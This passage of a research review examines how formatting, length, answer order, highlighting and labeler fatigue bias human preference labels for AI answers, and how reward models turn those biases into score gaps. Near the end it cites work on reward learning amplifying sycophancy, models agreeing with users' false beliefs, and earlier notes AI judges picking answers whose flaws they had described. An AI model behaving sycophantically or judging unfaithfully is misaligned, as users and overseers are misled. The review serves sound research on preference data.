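The test is useful for comparing people with AI judges but too small to measure what people prefer. Even if all 60 judgments were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 69%, which includes both no preference and a much larger preference than the French votes suggest. In those votes, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take roughly 2,900 independent judgments, although going from no formatting to full markdown is a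 larger change and might need fewer.

Voting sites could collect that many judgments quickly. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that these sites randomly add or remove formatting while keeping the content the same. If bold text matters mainly because it helps people navigate an unfamiliar answer, the change should affect votes more after one exchange than after several. Randomizing the formatting would also remove doubt about what kind of user continues a conversation, provided that researchers compare only the effects of formatting within each group.

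Such an experiment could separate contrast from appearance by formatting both answers equally and putting an error in one of them. Half the participants would see the sentence with the error in bold, and the other half would see the same amount of bold type on a sentence without an error. Contrast in the amount of formatting could not then explain a difference in the votes. If more people rejected the flawed answer when the error was in bold, the bold type would have changed their choice by changing what they noticed.

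## Do the layout of the pair and highlighted passages change the label?

People can judge the same AI answer differently depending on how it is presented. In one experiment, people who read the answers agreed with people who heard them on which was better hardly more often than chance. People scoring translations give lower scores when software has marked errors for them. Researchers know much less about how the layout of an ordinary labeling screen affects judgments, because most of the relevant experiments used other tasks or displays.

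### The same answers, read and heard

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 prompts, each with two answers, from a public collection of conversations between people and language models. They divided 94 participants into a group that read the answers and a group that heard them in a synthetic voice. Participants rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't show the number, then chose a winner or a tie. Each answer got about nine ratings in each group.

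Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was larger for readers. The same increase in length went with a rise of 4.92 points in text and 3.52 in audio. Both groups judged the same words, so better content in longer answers can't by itself explain the difference. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners can't skim an answer or see at a glance how long it is. If so, readers prefer longer answers partly because they can see the length, as a salience effect would predict. But a long answer also takes up more of a listener's time, which could lower its rating in audio even if seeing the length had no effect on readers.

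The evidence that length has a larger effect in text than in audio is weak (p = 0.045). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 3.02 points, so the true difference could be almost zero. In follow-up experiments on 30 of the prompts, the effect of length in audio varied with the voice, and it was close to zero when participants heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers.

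The researchers averaged each group's ratings and counted the answer with the higher average as that group's winner. The two groups picked the same winner for 53 of the 100 prompts, which is indistinguishable from chance. Agreement was low partly because many pairs were close. Two groups of nine readers would disagree about some close pairs anyway, so 53% should not be compared with perfect agreement. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clearer winner.

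Random error doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement, though. A statistical model fitted the data better when it allowed the effect of audio to vary from prompt to prompt (p < 0.001). Much of the disagreement came from 40 prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, which both groups had read as text. The groups picked different winners for 68% of these prompts, compared with 35% of the others.

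In optional written comments explaining their choices, readers mentioned "detail" more often than listeners did, and listeners mentioned "user" and "help" more often. This is consistent with readers giving more weight to how much an answer contains, but word counts from such comments are weak evidence.

### Does it matter which answer comes first?

Readers and listeners in this experiment received the two answers one after the other. They rated the second about 2.6 points higher, and the effect was similar in both groups. This is small compared with the median gap of 34 points between answers when readers declared a winner, so order would mostly affect close pairs.

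This result doesn't cover answers shown side by side. Participants in the mouse-tracking study PreferRead showed no bias toward either side, while Arena found a bias toward the left in its votes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's public data. They preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. But when they rated the answers individually, those that came first in the pairs also got the top rating more often (23% against 16%), so the first answers seem to have been slightly better, and their position may not have affected the choice.

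Broukhim and colleagues recommend numerical ratings partly because, in their view, nobody can correct a simple choice for order afterward. This is true of a single choice, but with many choices and a record of the order, researchers can estimate the average effect. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, did this by adding a term for order to the Bradley-Terry model. Leaving out the part of their formula that handles ties, the chance of choosing the first answer is

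$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2 + \delta)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers and $\delta$ is the advantage of coming first. If the scores are equal and $\delta$ is 0.1, people choose the first answer 52.5% of the time. A negative $\delta$ would mean they favor the second.

AI judges can be very sensitive to order. Ai and colleagues showed eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same pairs in both orders. Even the most consistent model's verdict changed with the order in 24% of cases, and the average was 31%. The two answers in each pair differed only in where an advertisement appeared, so many of the comparisons were close. These figures also can't substitute for data on human judgments, because a language model doesn't look at a screen as a person does.

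Published tests of whether layout changes human labelers' choices are hard to find. A simple test would be to show some labelers two chat answers side by side, show others the same answers one above the other or on separate screens, and compare their choices. The left-right difference in the webcam study was in where people looked, not what they chose. How fast an answer appears might also matter. Lambert remarks that a user may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

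### Two answers together or one at a time

Developers can also ask labelers to rate each answer alone, which the theory of joint evaluation predicts will change which attributes affect their judgment. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did both tasks on the same answers at different times, and changing the format changed about as many verdicts as changing the student. A student's ratings and choices matched exactly in 60% of cases, counting "no preference" as a separate verdict, while two different students comparing the same pair matched in 59%.

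Most of the mismatches were a preference in one format and none in the other. Only 12% were reversals, close to the 14% in the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues. Some of these reversals must be ordinary inconsistency, but we can't tell how many because the students didn't repeat either task in the same format. The two formats also made different pairs difficult. Only about a quarter of the items that produced strong disagreement between students in one format did so in the other.

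Dsouza and Kovatchev found no sign that comparisons produce better data than ratings, at least as measured by agreement between people. Developers usually prefer comparisons because they expect them to be easier and more reliable.

A screen without a tie option could give salience more influence. In this study, students had no preference in 20% of comparisons. Lambert notes that a scale with an even number of steps, such as the eight-step scale in Anthropic's early work, does not allow ties. Someone who sees no difference in quality must then choose for some other reason, and in the snack experiments brightness had the most influence when preferences were weak. If the screen allows ties, developers may drop the tied pairs before training, as Bansal and colleagues did, so the format also affects which pairs the reward model is trained on.

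The format can change which trained model looks best. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo produce one set of ratings and one set of comparisons, and trained a reward model on each. They then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one that each reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. People judged the selected answers against those of a reference model.

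| | Gain in win rate when people compared answers | Gain in win rate when people rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4 points |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5 points |

The gains are measured against the same language model without selection. Training on comparisons looked about twice as good when people compared answers, but slightly worse when they rated them. The one-point difference in the last column is too small to rely on. The larger difference suggests that, if comparison favors certain features, a developer who uses it for both training and testing will mistake a stronger tendency toward those features for an improvement.

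The clearest evidence that comparison can favor superficially attractive answers comes from tests of AI judges. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested several models on 319 pairs in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked good but did not follow it. They also used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs. The table shows how often the AI judge agreed with the human verdict, as a percentage.

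| AI judge | Misleading pairs, rated singly | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, rated singly | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparing the two answers made every judge more accurate on ordinary pairs but less accurate on misleading ones. When comparing, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the misleading answer almost two thirds of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on misleading pairs fell by only about two points. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current AI judges behave.

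The judges sometimes chose an answer despite noticing its flaws. Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain its reasoning and read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong verdict. In 64, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. This is the kind of mistake the wine model describes, in which the judge has the information but gives it the wrong weight. However, a language model's explanation may not reflect what determined its verdict.

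Some labeling platforms combine the two formats. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes one where people score each answer separately for properties such as factual grounding and safety before comparing the answers side by side. Jeong and colleagues similarly had AI judges write about each answer separately before comparing them. On misleading pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% but made almost no difference for GPT-4o. These studies did not test whether scoring answers separately first would help human labelers.

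### A number beside each option

A labeling screen can also display information about the options, such as a word count or the number of sources. An experiment with a simple driving game suggests that people give more weight to a number when they can see it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people choose between short routes on a grid. A route lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. The results may not carry over to chat answers, because these were sequential decisions, where each move affects what is possible later.

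People can judge a route by the points it has earned so far or by how much worse it is than the best possible route, which economists and computer scientists call regret. Suppose the goal is ten moves away, and going straight there would earn 50 − 10 = 40 points. One route makes three moves toward the goal. It has earned −3 points so far, but it can still reach 40 in total, so its regret is zero. Another makes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up two coins. It has earned −1 point so far, but it needs 13 more moves to reach the goal and can finish with only −1 + 50 − 13 = 36 points. Its regret is 4, so it is the worse route by that measure even though it has earned more points so far.

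In the first study, one group saw each route's points so far, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Each group had about 40 people. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the number, but participants' choices still shifted toward whichever one they saw (p < 0.01 for both). Everyone had already learned the rules, so the display mainly saved them some arithmetic. As with the music dictionaries, people seem to have given a quantity more weight when it was easier to compare.

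In the second study, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it when choosing. The training also moved choices in the intended direction (p < 0.01 for both), with ten people in each group.

The third study changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes made choices follow the points earned so far slightly more closely (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect on how closely choices followed regret. Each group had only nine people, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

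A follow-up used a game with an element of chance and asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers expected this wording to make people consider where a path was likely to lead. It had no detectable effect of that kind, but it moved choices toward regret (p < 0.05). Small changes in wording can therefore have effects that the question's writer did not intend.

None of this shows that the displays or questions misled anyone. Points so far and regret are both reasonable ways to judge a route, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to influence people so their choices would match what the learning algorithm assumed. A word count beside a chat answer would be harder to defend, because it would make length easier to compare without helping the labeler check anything else.

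### Software that marks the mistakes

Software that highlights possible errors saves people from searching for them but also influences where they look. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested this with 21 professional translators. The translators marked errors in German translations of English text and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. In one condition, a system based on GPT-4 had already marked likely errors, and the translators could change, remove or add marks.

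| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per passage | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two people's scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with the same person's scores two months later | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Time per passage fell modestly. Time per error fell by more than half, largely because the passages had over three times as many marked errors, most of them supplied by the software.

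Scores also fell by about five points. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the marks drew attention to errors in a translation. The lower scores might be more accurate if people had been overlooking real errors, or too harsh if the marks led them to give minor errors too much weight. The better agreement is also ambiguous, because people who see the same marks may agree either because the marks are right or because the marks push them all in the same direction.

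To check whether the translators relied too much on the software, the researchers garbled part of some translations and left the damage unmarked. An attentive translator should have scored the garbled version below the original, and translators did so in 86% of cases without AI marks and 76% with them. Yet translators with AI marks marked the damage themselves more often, 71% of the time compared with 56%. So the AI marks did not stop people from finding other errors, but they may have made the final scores less sensitive to those errors.

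Other results are also evidence against blind acceptance. When a passage had a single AI mark, the translators removed it in 28% of cases. They made about as many corrections at the end of the work as at the beginning. They accepted 84% of the software's marks just before a garbled passage but only 73% just after one, so they seem to have noticed that the software could miss things.

The software may still have introduced its own bias. One of the translation systems under test used GPT-4, the same model that marked the errors. That system came first both in the software's ranking and in the ranking by translators who had seen the marks. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign that the method favors systems built on the model that does the marking, and suggest using a different model to mark the errors.

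If the same effects occur when people compare chat answers, a general drop in scores would matter little, because it would lower the scores of both answers. The marks would change the label when they fell unevenly between the two. Suppose each answer contains two errors, but the software finds both in one answer and neither in the other. A labeler who trusts the marks will probably choose the unmarked answer. The passages in the translation study averaged 18 words, so the translators could easily read everything. In a 300-word answer, marks would save more searching, but a labeler might also skip more of the unmarked text.

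Labelers sometimes do the highlighting themselves. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they highlighted what they liked and disliked in both answers before choosing between them. This may encourage closer reading, since they have to find something to highlight. It could also lead them to weigh faults that are easy to point to more heavily than omissions, which can't be highlighted.

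### A label that says "Sponsored"

Ai and colleagues' advertising experiment comes close to directly testing the effect of marking passages in chat answers. They inserted a short advertisement into 258 conversations, placing it before, early in, late in or after the answer. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs. In one condition the advertisement looked like part of the answer, and in the other it carried the label "Sponsored".

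Without the label, people preferred an advertisement late in the answer to one at the end in about 56% of the comparisons where they had a preference, but with the label, they preferred the end about 59% of the time. The researchers calculated these percentages from position scores, which they estimated using all the comparisons. In both conditions, people liked the advertisement least at the beginning, although they found it easy to notice there.

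Making part of an answer more noticeable can therefore count against the answer, as a salient high price counts against a wine in the wine model. But the label also tells readers that someone paid for the sentence. Readers who object to an advertisement in the middle of an answer only after learning that it is one have a good reason to change their minds. Putting a box or a color around the same sentence, with no explanation, would separate the effect of attention from the effect of the information. The software also adjusted the wording of each advertisement to fit its position, so the versions differed slightly in wording as well as position.

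### Haste, fatigue and strain

Labelers who are tired or in a hurry might rely more on what stands out, but there is little direct evidence that they do. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, participants worked faster as they went through their 20 pairs, and readers sped up more than listeners. Average ratings stayed the same, and the researchers conclude that sessions of up to an hour are viable.

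But stable average ratings can't rule out a growing bias. If people rated long answers three points higher by the end of a session than at the start, and short answers three points lower, the average wouldn't change as long as there were equal numbers of each. To detect this, researchers would have to test whether the effect of length grows over the session. The readers also worked for less than half an hour, at an average of 79 seconds per pair, which is much less than a paid labeler's working day.

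Haste may make labelers careless without biasing them toward any particular kind of answer. In one of the audio follow-ups, participants agreed with each other very little, and the researchers traced this to a group who barely distinguished between the answers. When they excluded the faster half of the participants, the rating gap behind a typical choice returned to its usual level. If hurried labelers give nearly the same rating to everything, they weaken the signal in the data without favoring longer or tidier answers.

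Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge routes in one game and then tested them in another. Those who had learned to judge by the points scored so far continued to do so, but those who had learned to calculate regret, which is harder, showed no detectable effect of the training. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that fatigue explains the result. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary fatigue independently of difficulty.

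*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked fatigue in people comparing AI answers. It reports that label quality declined less over long sessions when the format let labelers record hesitation as well as preference. Each format had only five labelers, so a few unusually careful people could account for the difference.

The 2026 proposal by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk is about strain more than ordinary tiredness. They hypothesize that people who work for long periods under stress or with disturbing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support and validation. The effect should be strongest for prompts about distress or loneliness and weak for neutral questions. The proposal presents no new data on labelers' choices, and most of the evidence that this kind of work is stressful comes from content moderation.

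The proposal also explains why a large workforce offers less protection than it seems to. People who share an employer, a schedule and the same kind of material may make similar judgments for that reason. If labelers work in groups of $n$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, the number of labelers is effectively smaller by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 labelers and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 labelers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation is an assumption, because nobody has measured it among people who label AI answers. A smaller effective sample makes a bias that labelers share harder to estimate, but does not reduce the bias itself.

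Companies could test much of this with records they may already have. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using the timestamps on labels to see whether preferences drift during a session or after labelers have judged a series of distressing prompts. They would adjust for changes in topic, instructions and the model that wrote the answers. If preferences stayed stable after these adjustments, the hypothesis would lose support. The same records could show whether labelers choose the longer answer more often in the last hour of a shift than in the first.

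## When is a preference for the answer that stands out a mistake?

Labelers who pick longer or more formatted answers may have a stable preference for them, or may be making a choice they would reverse on reflection. Research on what longer answers contain and on how tastes differ supports the first explanation. Research on people who judge similar material more than once supports the view that many labels result from passing influences, though less firmly than its headline numbers suggest.

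### What the extra words contain

Formatting and length can both be useful. A user who wants to know when the 2006 president left office can quickly find the label "Left office" in the invented Answer B, even though the date beside it is wrong. Longer answers also tend to leave less out. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a cue that the user liked short answers cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items they included fell from 88% to 70%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share fell from 96% to 89%. Most of the loss was due to the shorter length. A labeler who picks the longer answer without checking it may therefore pick the more complete one.

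Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judgments mainly through information. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and tone and doesn't depend on length. $H$ is information mass, measured by conditional entropy, which rises as the text contains more varied content.

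In one test, GPT-4 was both writer and judge. Pasting an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the result lost more often than it won against ordinary answers. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Asking for more detail raised the win rate, and asking for brevity lowered it. Answers averaging 708 words beat the ordinary ones 71% of the time, but the win rate fell to 67% for answers averaging 913 words.

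An answer that repeats itself three times looks broken, though, so its loss doesn't prove that ordinary padding fails. *Judging the Judges* tested subtler padding with 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. Three AI judges leaned toward the padded version. They also chose a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, so they seem to have responded to both length and completeness.

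Hu and colleagues also had 25 people with expertise in language models compare answers. Detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's ordinary answers, but 56.0% against answers of similar length, so matching the lengths removed about half of the advantage. Both the information account and a preference for visible length predict this, because a longer answer usually has more information as well as more words. The matching was also loose, since each length band was 200 words wide and a 50-word answer could still face one of 190 words.

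Even under the information account, preferring a longer answer can be a mistake. Conditional entropy counts both true and false statements as information, and correctness enters the account only through the desirability term. Answer B has more information mass than Answer A, but one of its details that look like extra information is the wrong date.

### People disagree about length

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that labelers often disagree over length, which they would not do if long answers appealed to everyone. The researchers examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several labelers per pair of answers, where preferences diverged on 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively. They then read samples of these diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

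| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Sensible people could prefer either answer.

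This is good evidence against a universal tendency to favor longer answers, but the tendency could still be common among labelers whose tastes vary. If 60% of labelers favor the longer answer and 40% the shorter one, they often disagree, and the reward model still learns to favor length. The researchers also inferred the causes from the answers without asking the labelers, so someone who wanted the necklace factors would look the same as someone who only noticed the longer answer.

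A preliminary study, *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, offers similar evidence. The styles that predicted preferences differed between datasets. In an experiment where ten people adjusted an answer's style with sliders, the styles they liked varied with personality, but the sample is so small that the links with particular traits are very uncertain.

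### Labels without a preference behind them

The opposing view draws on survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave nearly random answers. They had no opinion but replied anyway. In Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, a retitled version of the paper on harm ratings discussed earlier, the researchers apply this idea to labeling. They sort labelers' responses into four kinds:

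| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Sign to look for | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | The rating changes when the same item comes back later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever is salient | The rating changes with wording or framing | Ask in a better way |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task or inattention | Illogical ratings, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen labelers |
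| Genuine preference | An attitude the person holds | The rating survives changes of time and wording | Train on it |

The idea that salience distorts judgment fits best when people construct their preferences as they answer. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about an issue and base their answer on whichever are salient at the moment. One participant rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 out of 100 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other.

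These checks all test for inconsistency, so they can miss a salience distortion that is consistent. A labeler who always picks the answer with more bold text will pass a test that repeats the same pair on the same screen. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap when people interpret "helpful" differently, since each person may apply their own reading consistently.

### Were the similar prompts really the same?

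Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one, PRISM, people around the world wrote their own prompts and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers found 683 cases where one person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points.

An appendix to the paper uses the same similarity cutoff but reports 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. Many of these probably involve different answers to the same prompt. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, and people should score different answers differently. The smaller set has the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers, and only 44 of those came from the same model.

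In those 44 cases, the scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant scored the same reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The paper doesn't report how many identical exchanges received similar scores, so we can't tell from these cases how common such swings are.

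Some of the 44 cases may not be changes over time, either. After the opening prompt, PRISM showed two answers from the same model at each turn, and these could be identical. In one case, a participant thanks the model for investment advice, and few people would type the same sentence in two separate conversations and get the same reply. If the two copies appeared together, the difference in scores reflects how people use a slider to rate identical answers rather than a change of opinion. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also reports that scores bunch at 1, 50 and 100, which suggests that some ratings were rough.

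The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. A language model created the prompts by writing 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, so similar prompts often differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven similar pairs, and one researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent.

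| Pair judged equivalent | Average harm ratings | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives' education | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Even these pairs are open to doubt. Only one of the app prompts specifies "without exploiting them", and for a different pair the researcher treated a stated safety purpose as a reason for a lower harm rating. One reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms, which could sound like sabotage, while the other mentions maximizing power output, which could sound like reckless engineering.

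In the app pair, many individuals changed their rating, but the changes mostly canceled out and the average barely moved. In the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points. Only a shift in the average like this one would push a reward model in one direction. If the two reactor requests are equivalent, this drop is the paper's best evidence that wording alone can move a group's judgment.

The finding that filtering out inconsistent people flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts also appears overstated. It comes from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent half reached a different majority verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, and panels of the less consistent half did so on 11. The published figure appears to add the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Filtering out the less consistent half changed only 17 verdicts, or 11%. Most of the prompts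 were also deliberately borderline, which makes a majority easy to flip.

"Inconsistent" also had an unusual meaning here, describing people whose ratings varied widely among prompts on the same theme relative to their ratings in general. Someone who rates a predator's request as harmful but a parent's question about online safety as harmless would score as less consistent than someone who rates both as very harmful. The less consistent half also gave lower harm ratings on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that unstable judgments are more permissive. It could equally mean that these people drew sharper distinctions.

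Neither dataset directly tests the preference for long or formatted answers. PluriHarms participants rated prompts, not answers, and PRISM told models to stay under 50 words so that length would not confound the results.

### Testing the choice of Answer B

Suppose a labeler has picked Answer B, which has a heading, bold labels and the wrong departure date. One way to look for a mistake is to change only the display and see whether the choice reverses. A single reversal means little, because people often change their minds between close options, but random changes should go in both directions about equally. If 100 labelers judge the pair in both displays, and 25 switch from B to A while 10 switch from A to B, the net movement of 15 suggests that the display affected their choices.

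What a switch in preference shows depends on what was changed. Stripping the bold labels and bullets from B makes it harder to scan, so a labeler who then prefers A may be responding sensibly to a less convenient answer. The different verdicts of readers and listeners are hard to interpret for the same reason. Swapping the two answers' sides is a better test because almost nobody would defend a preference for the left, but it can't detect a bias toward bold text. To test for that bias, an experimenter could keep B's structure and make its type less prominent, for instance by unbolding the labels while leaving each on its own line. If people then switched to A, ease of scanning would be a less likely explanation for their original preference.

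Another approach is to have the labeler read both answers carefully and choose again. A labeler who switches to A after checking the dates made a mistake the first time, while one who stays with B has a preference, though an odd one for this prompt. No fact settles the necklace question, so the choice made after a careful second reading may be the best evidence available.

The request to reconsider must not itself bias the choice. "Check the dates" draws attention to the dates, and any request to choose again may suggest that the first choice was wrong. A fairer method would ask everyone, including those who picked A, to summarize both answers and then reconsider. Asking for reasons is less useful, because when an experimenter secretly swaps people's choices, they sometimes defend the option they didn't choose.

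The last test compares the choice with a checkable fact. Answer B gets the departure date wrong, so a label that favors it is a bad label for this prompt, whatever the labeler thinks. This test also works on a large scale. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were longer than rejected ones, while preference was negatively associated with scores for safety-critical qualities. These scores involve more judgment than checking a date, but they don't depend on which answer the labeler liked.

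A factual error in the preferred answer shows that the choice was wrong but not why. The labeler may not have known the date, may have stopped reading before the last bullet, or may have trusted the neat layout. Showing the same answers with different formatting would help separate these causes. If 40 of 100 labelers chose B with plain labels and 55 chose it with bold ones, ignorance of the date could explain the 40, but the bold type would have caused the other 15 mistakes.

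## How does a reward model learn the distortion?

A reward model that learns a preference for a surface feature adds a bonus to the score of any answer with that feature. The size of the bonus depends on how often labelers choose answers with the feature and on which pairs they see. In one experiment, a few hundred one-sided labels were enough to create a strong preference for bold text or lists. But reward models also favor some features, such as jargon, much more than people do, so not every bias in a reward model is copied from the labelers.

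### From a share of choices to a bonus

A counterfactual pair consists of two answers that are the same except for one feature, such as bold text. The reward gap is the difference in learned reward between answers with the feature and answers without it. Suppose labelers see many counterfactual pairs and choose the answer with the feature in a share $p$ of them. If the reward gap is $g$, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that this answer wins with probability $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the average training loss is

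$$L(g) = -p \ln \sigma(g) - (1-p) \ln (1 - \sigma(g))$$

Training looks for the gap with the lowest loss. The slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dg} = \sigma(g) - p$$

While the predicted share is below the real one, the slope is negative, so a larger gap lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when the two shares are equal, which gives

$$g^* = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If labelers choose the bold answer 60% of the time, the best score gap is again 0.405, and if they choose it 52% of the time, the best gap is 0.08. If they choose it every time, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap then stops growing only when training ends or a penalty on large scores limits it.

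At a 60% share, labelers still choose the plain answer four times in ten. A reward model that learns the gap exactly scores the bold answer 0.405 higher in every counterfactual pair, so a modest preference among labelers becomes a consistent one in the scores.

Ordinary response pairs also differ in substance, which makes the bonus harder to predict. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research in which the longer answer won 56% to 63% of comparisons across open preference datasets. If a reward model could detect only length, these win rates would produce reward gaps of 0.24 to 0.53 between the longer and shorter answers. If the longer answers won because they were more complete, the model would need a length bonus only if it couldn't recognize completeness and had to use length as a substitute.

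### One score for every comparison

Salience theory predicts that the weight on a feature changes from pair to pair, but a reward model scores each answer separately. A single score can still capture some of this variation. If the reward grows with the logarithm of the word count, the difference in reward between two answers depends only on the ratio of their lengths. A reward model that gives a 200-word answer a 60% chance of being preferred to a 100-word one would then give a 1,100-word answer only a 51% chance against a 1,000-word one.

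A single score can't capture influences on the label that don't appear in the answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but is not an input to the reward model, and give irrational choice as one example. Suppose labelers with plenty of time split evenly between a bold answer and an otherwise identical plain one, while hurried labelers choose the bold one 70% of the time. The learned score gap between the answers is 0.405 if half the labels come from hurried people and 0.75 if nine in ten do, and neither value matches the preferences of either group.

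The reward model's input also leaves out the other answer that the rater saw on the screen. In an invented example, a user asks who was president in 2006 and when he left office, and there are three answers. Answer A is short and correct. Answers B and C are longer than A and equal in length, and both give the same wrong date, B in its last line and C in its first.

| Pair | What labelers notice | Choice |
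|---|---|---|
| A and B | The extra detail in B, but rarely the error | 60% choose B |
| A and C | Two conflicting dates near the top | 90% choose A |
| B and C | No conflict, since both give the same date | 60% choose B |

No three scores can reproduce these choices. Scores that fit the first two rows would predict that B beats C 93% of the time, but labelers choose B only 60% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs are equally common and labels are plentiful, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on each answer's average chance of beating the others. That average is 65% for A, 60% for B and 25% for C. A therefore gets the highest score, although most labelers prefer B when they compare the two directly.

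The average depends on which answers developers use for comparison, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes explicit in its definition of the Borda score. With equal numbers of each pair in the example, the best-fitting scores put A ahead of B by about 0.15. If the labelers behave the same way but 80% of comparisons are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other two pairs, B comes out ahead by 0.31.

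For a feature that is either present or absent, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which comparisons matter. Their subject is sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the algebra applies to bold text as well. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer has the feature and the other doesn't, can create a reward gap. If the scores can reproduce labelers' choices exactly, the average gap equals the average log-odds over the mixed pairs:

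$$\Delta = \text{average of } \ln \frac{P(\text{featured answer wins})}{1 - P(\text{featured answer wins})}$$

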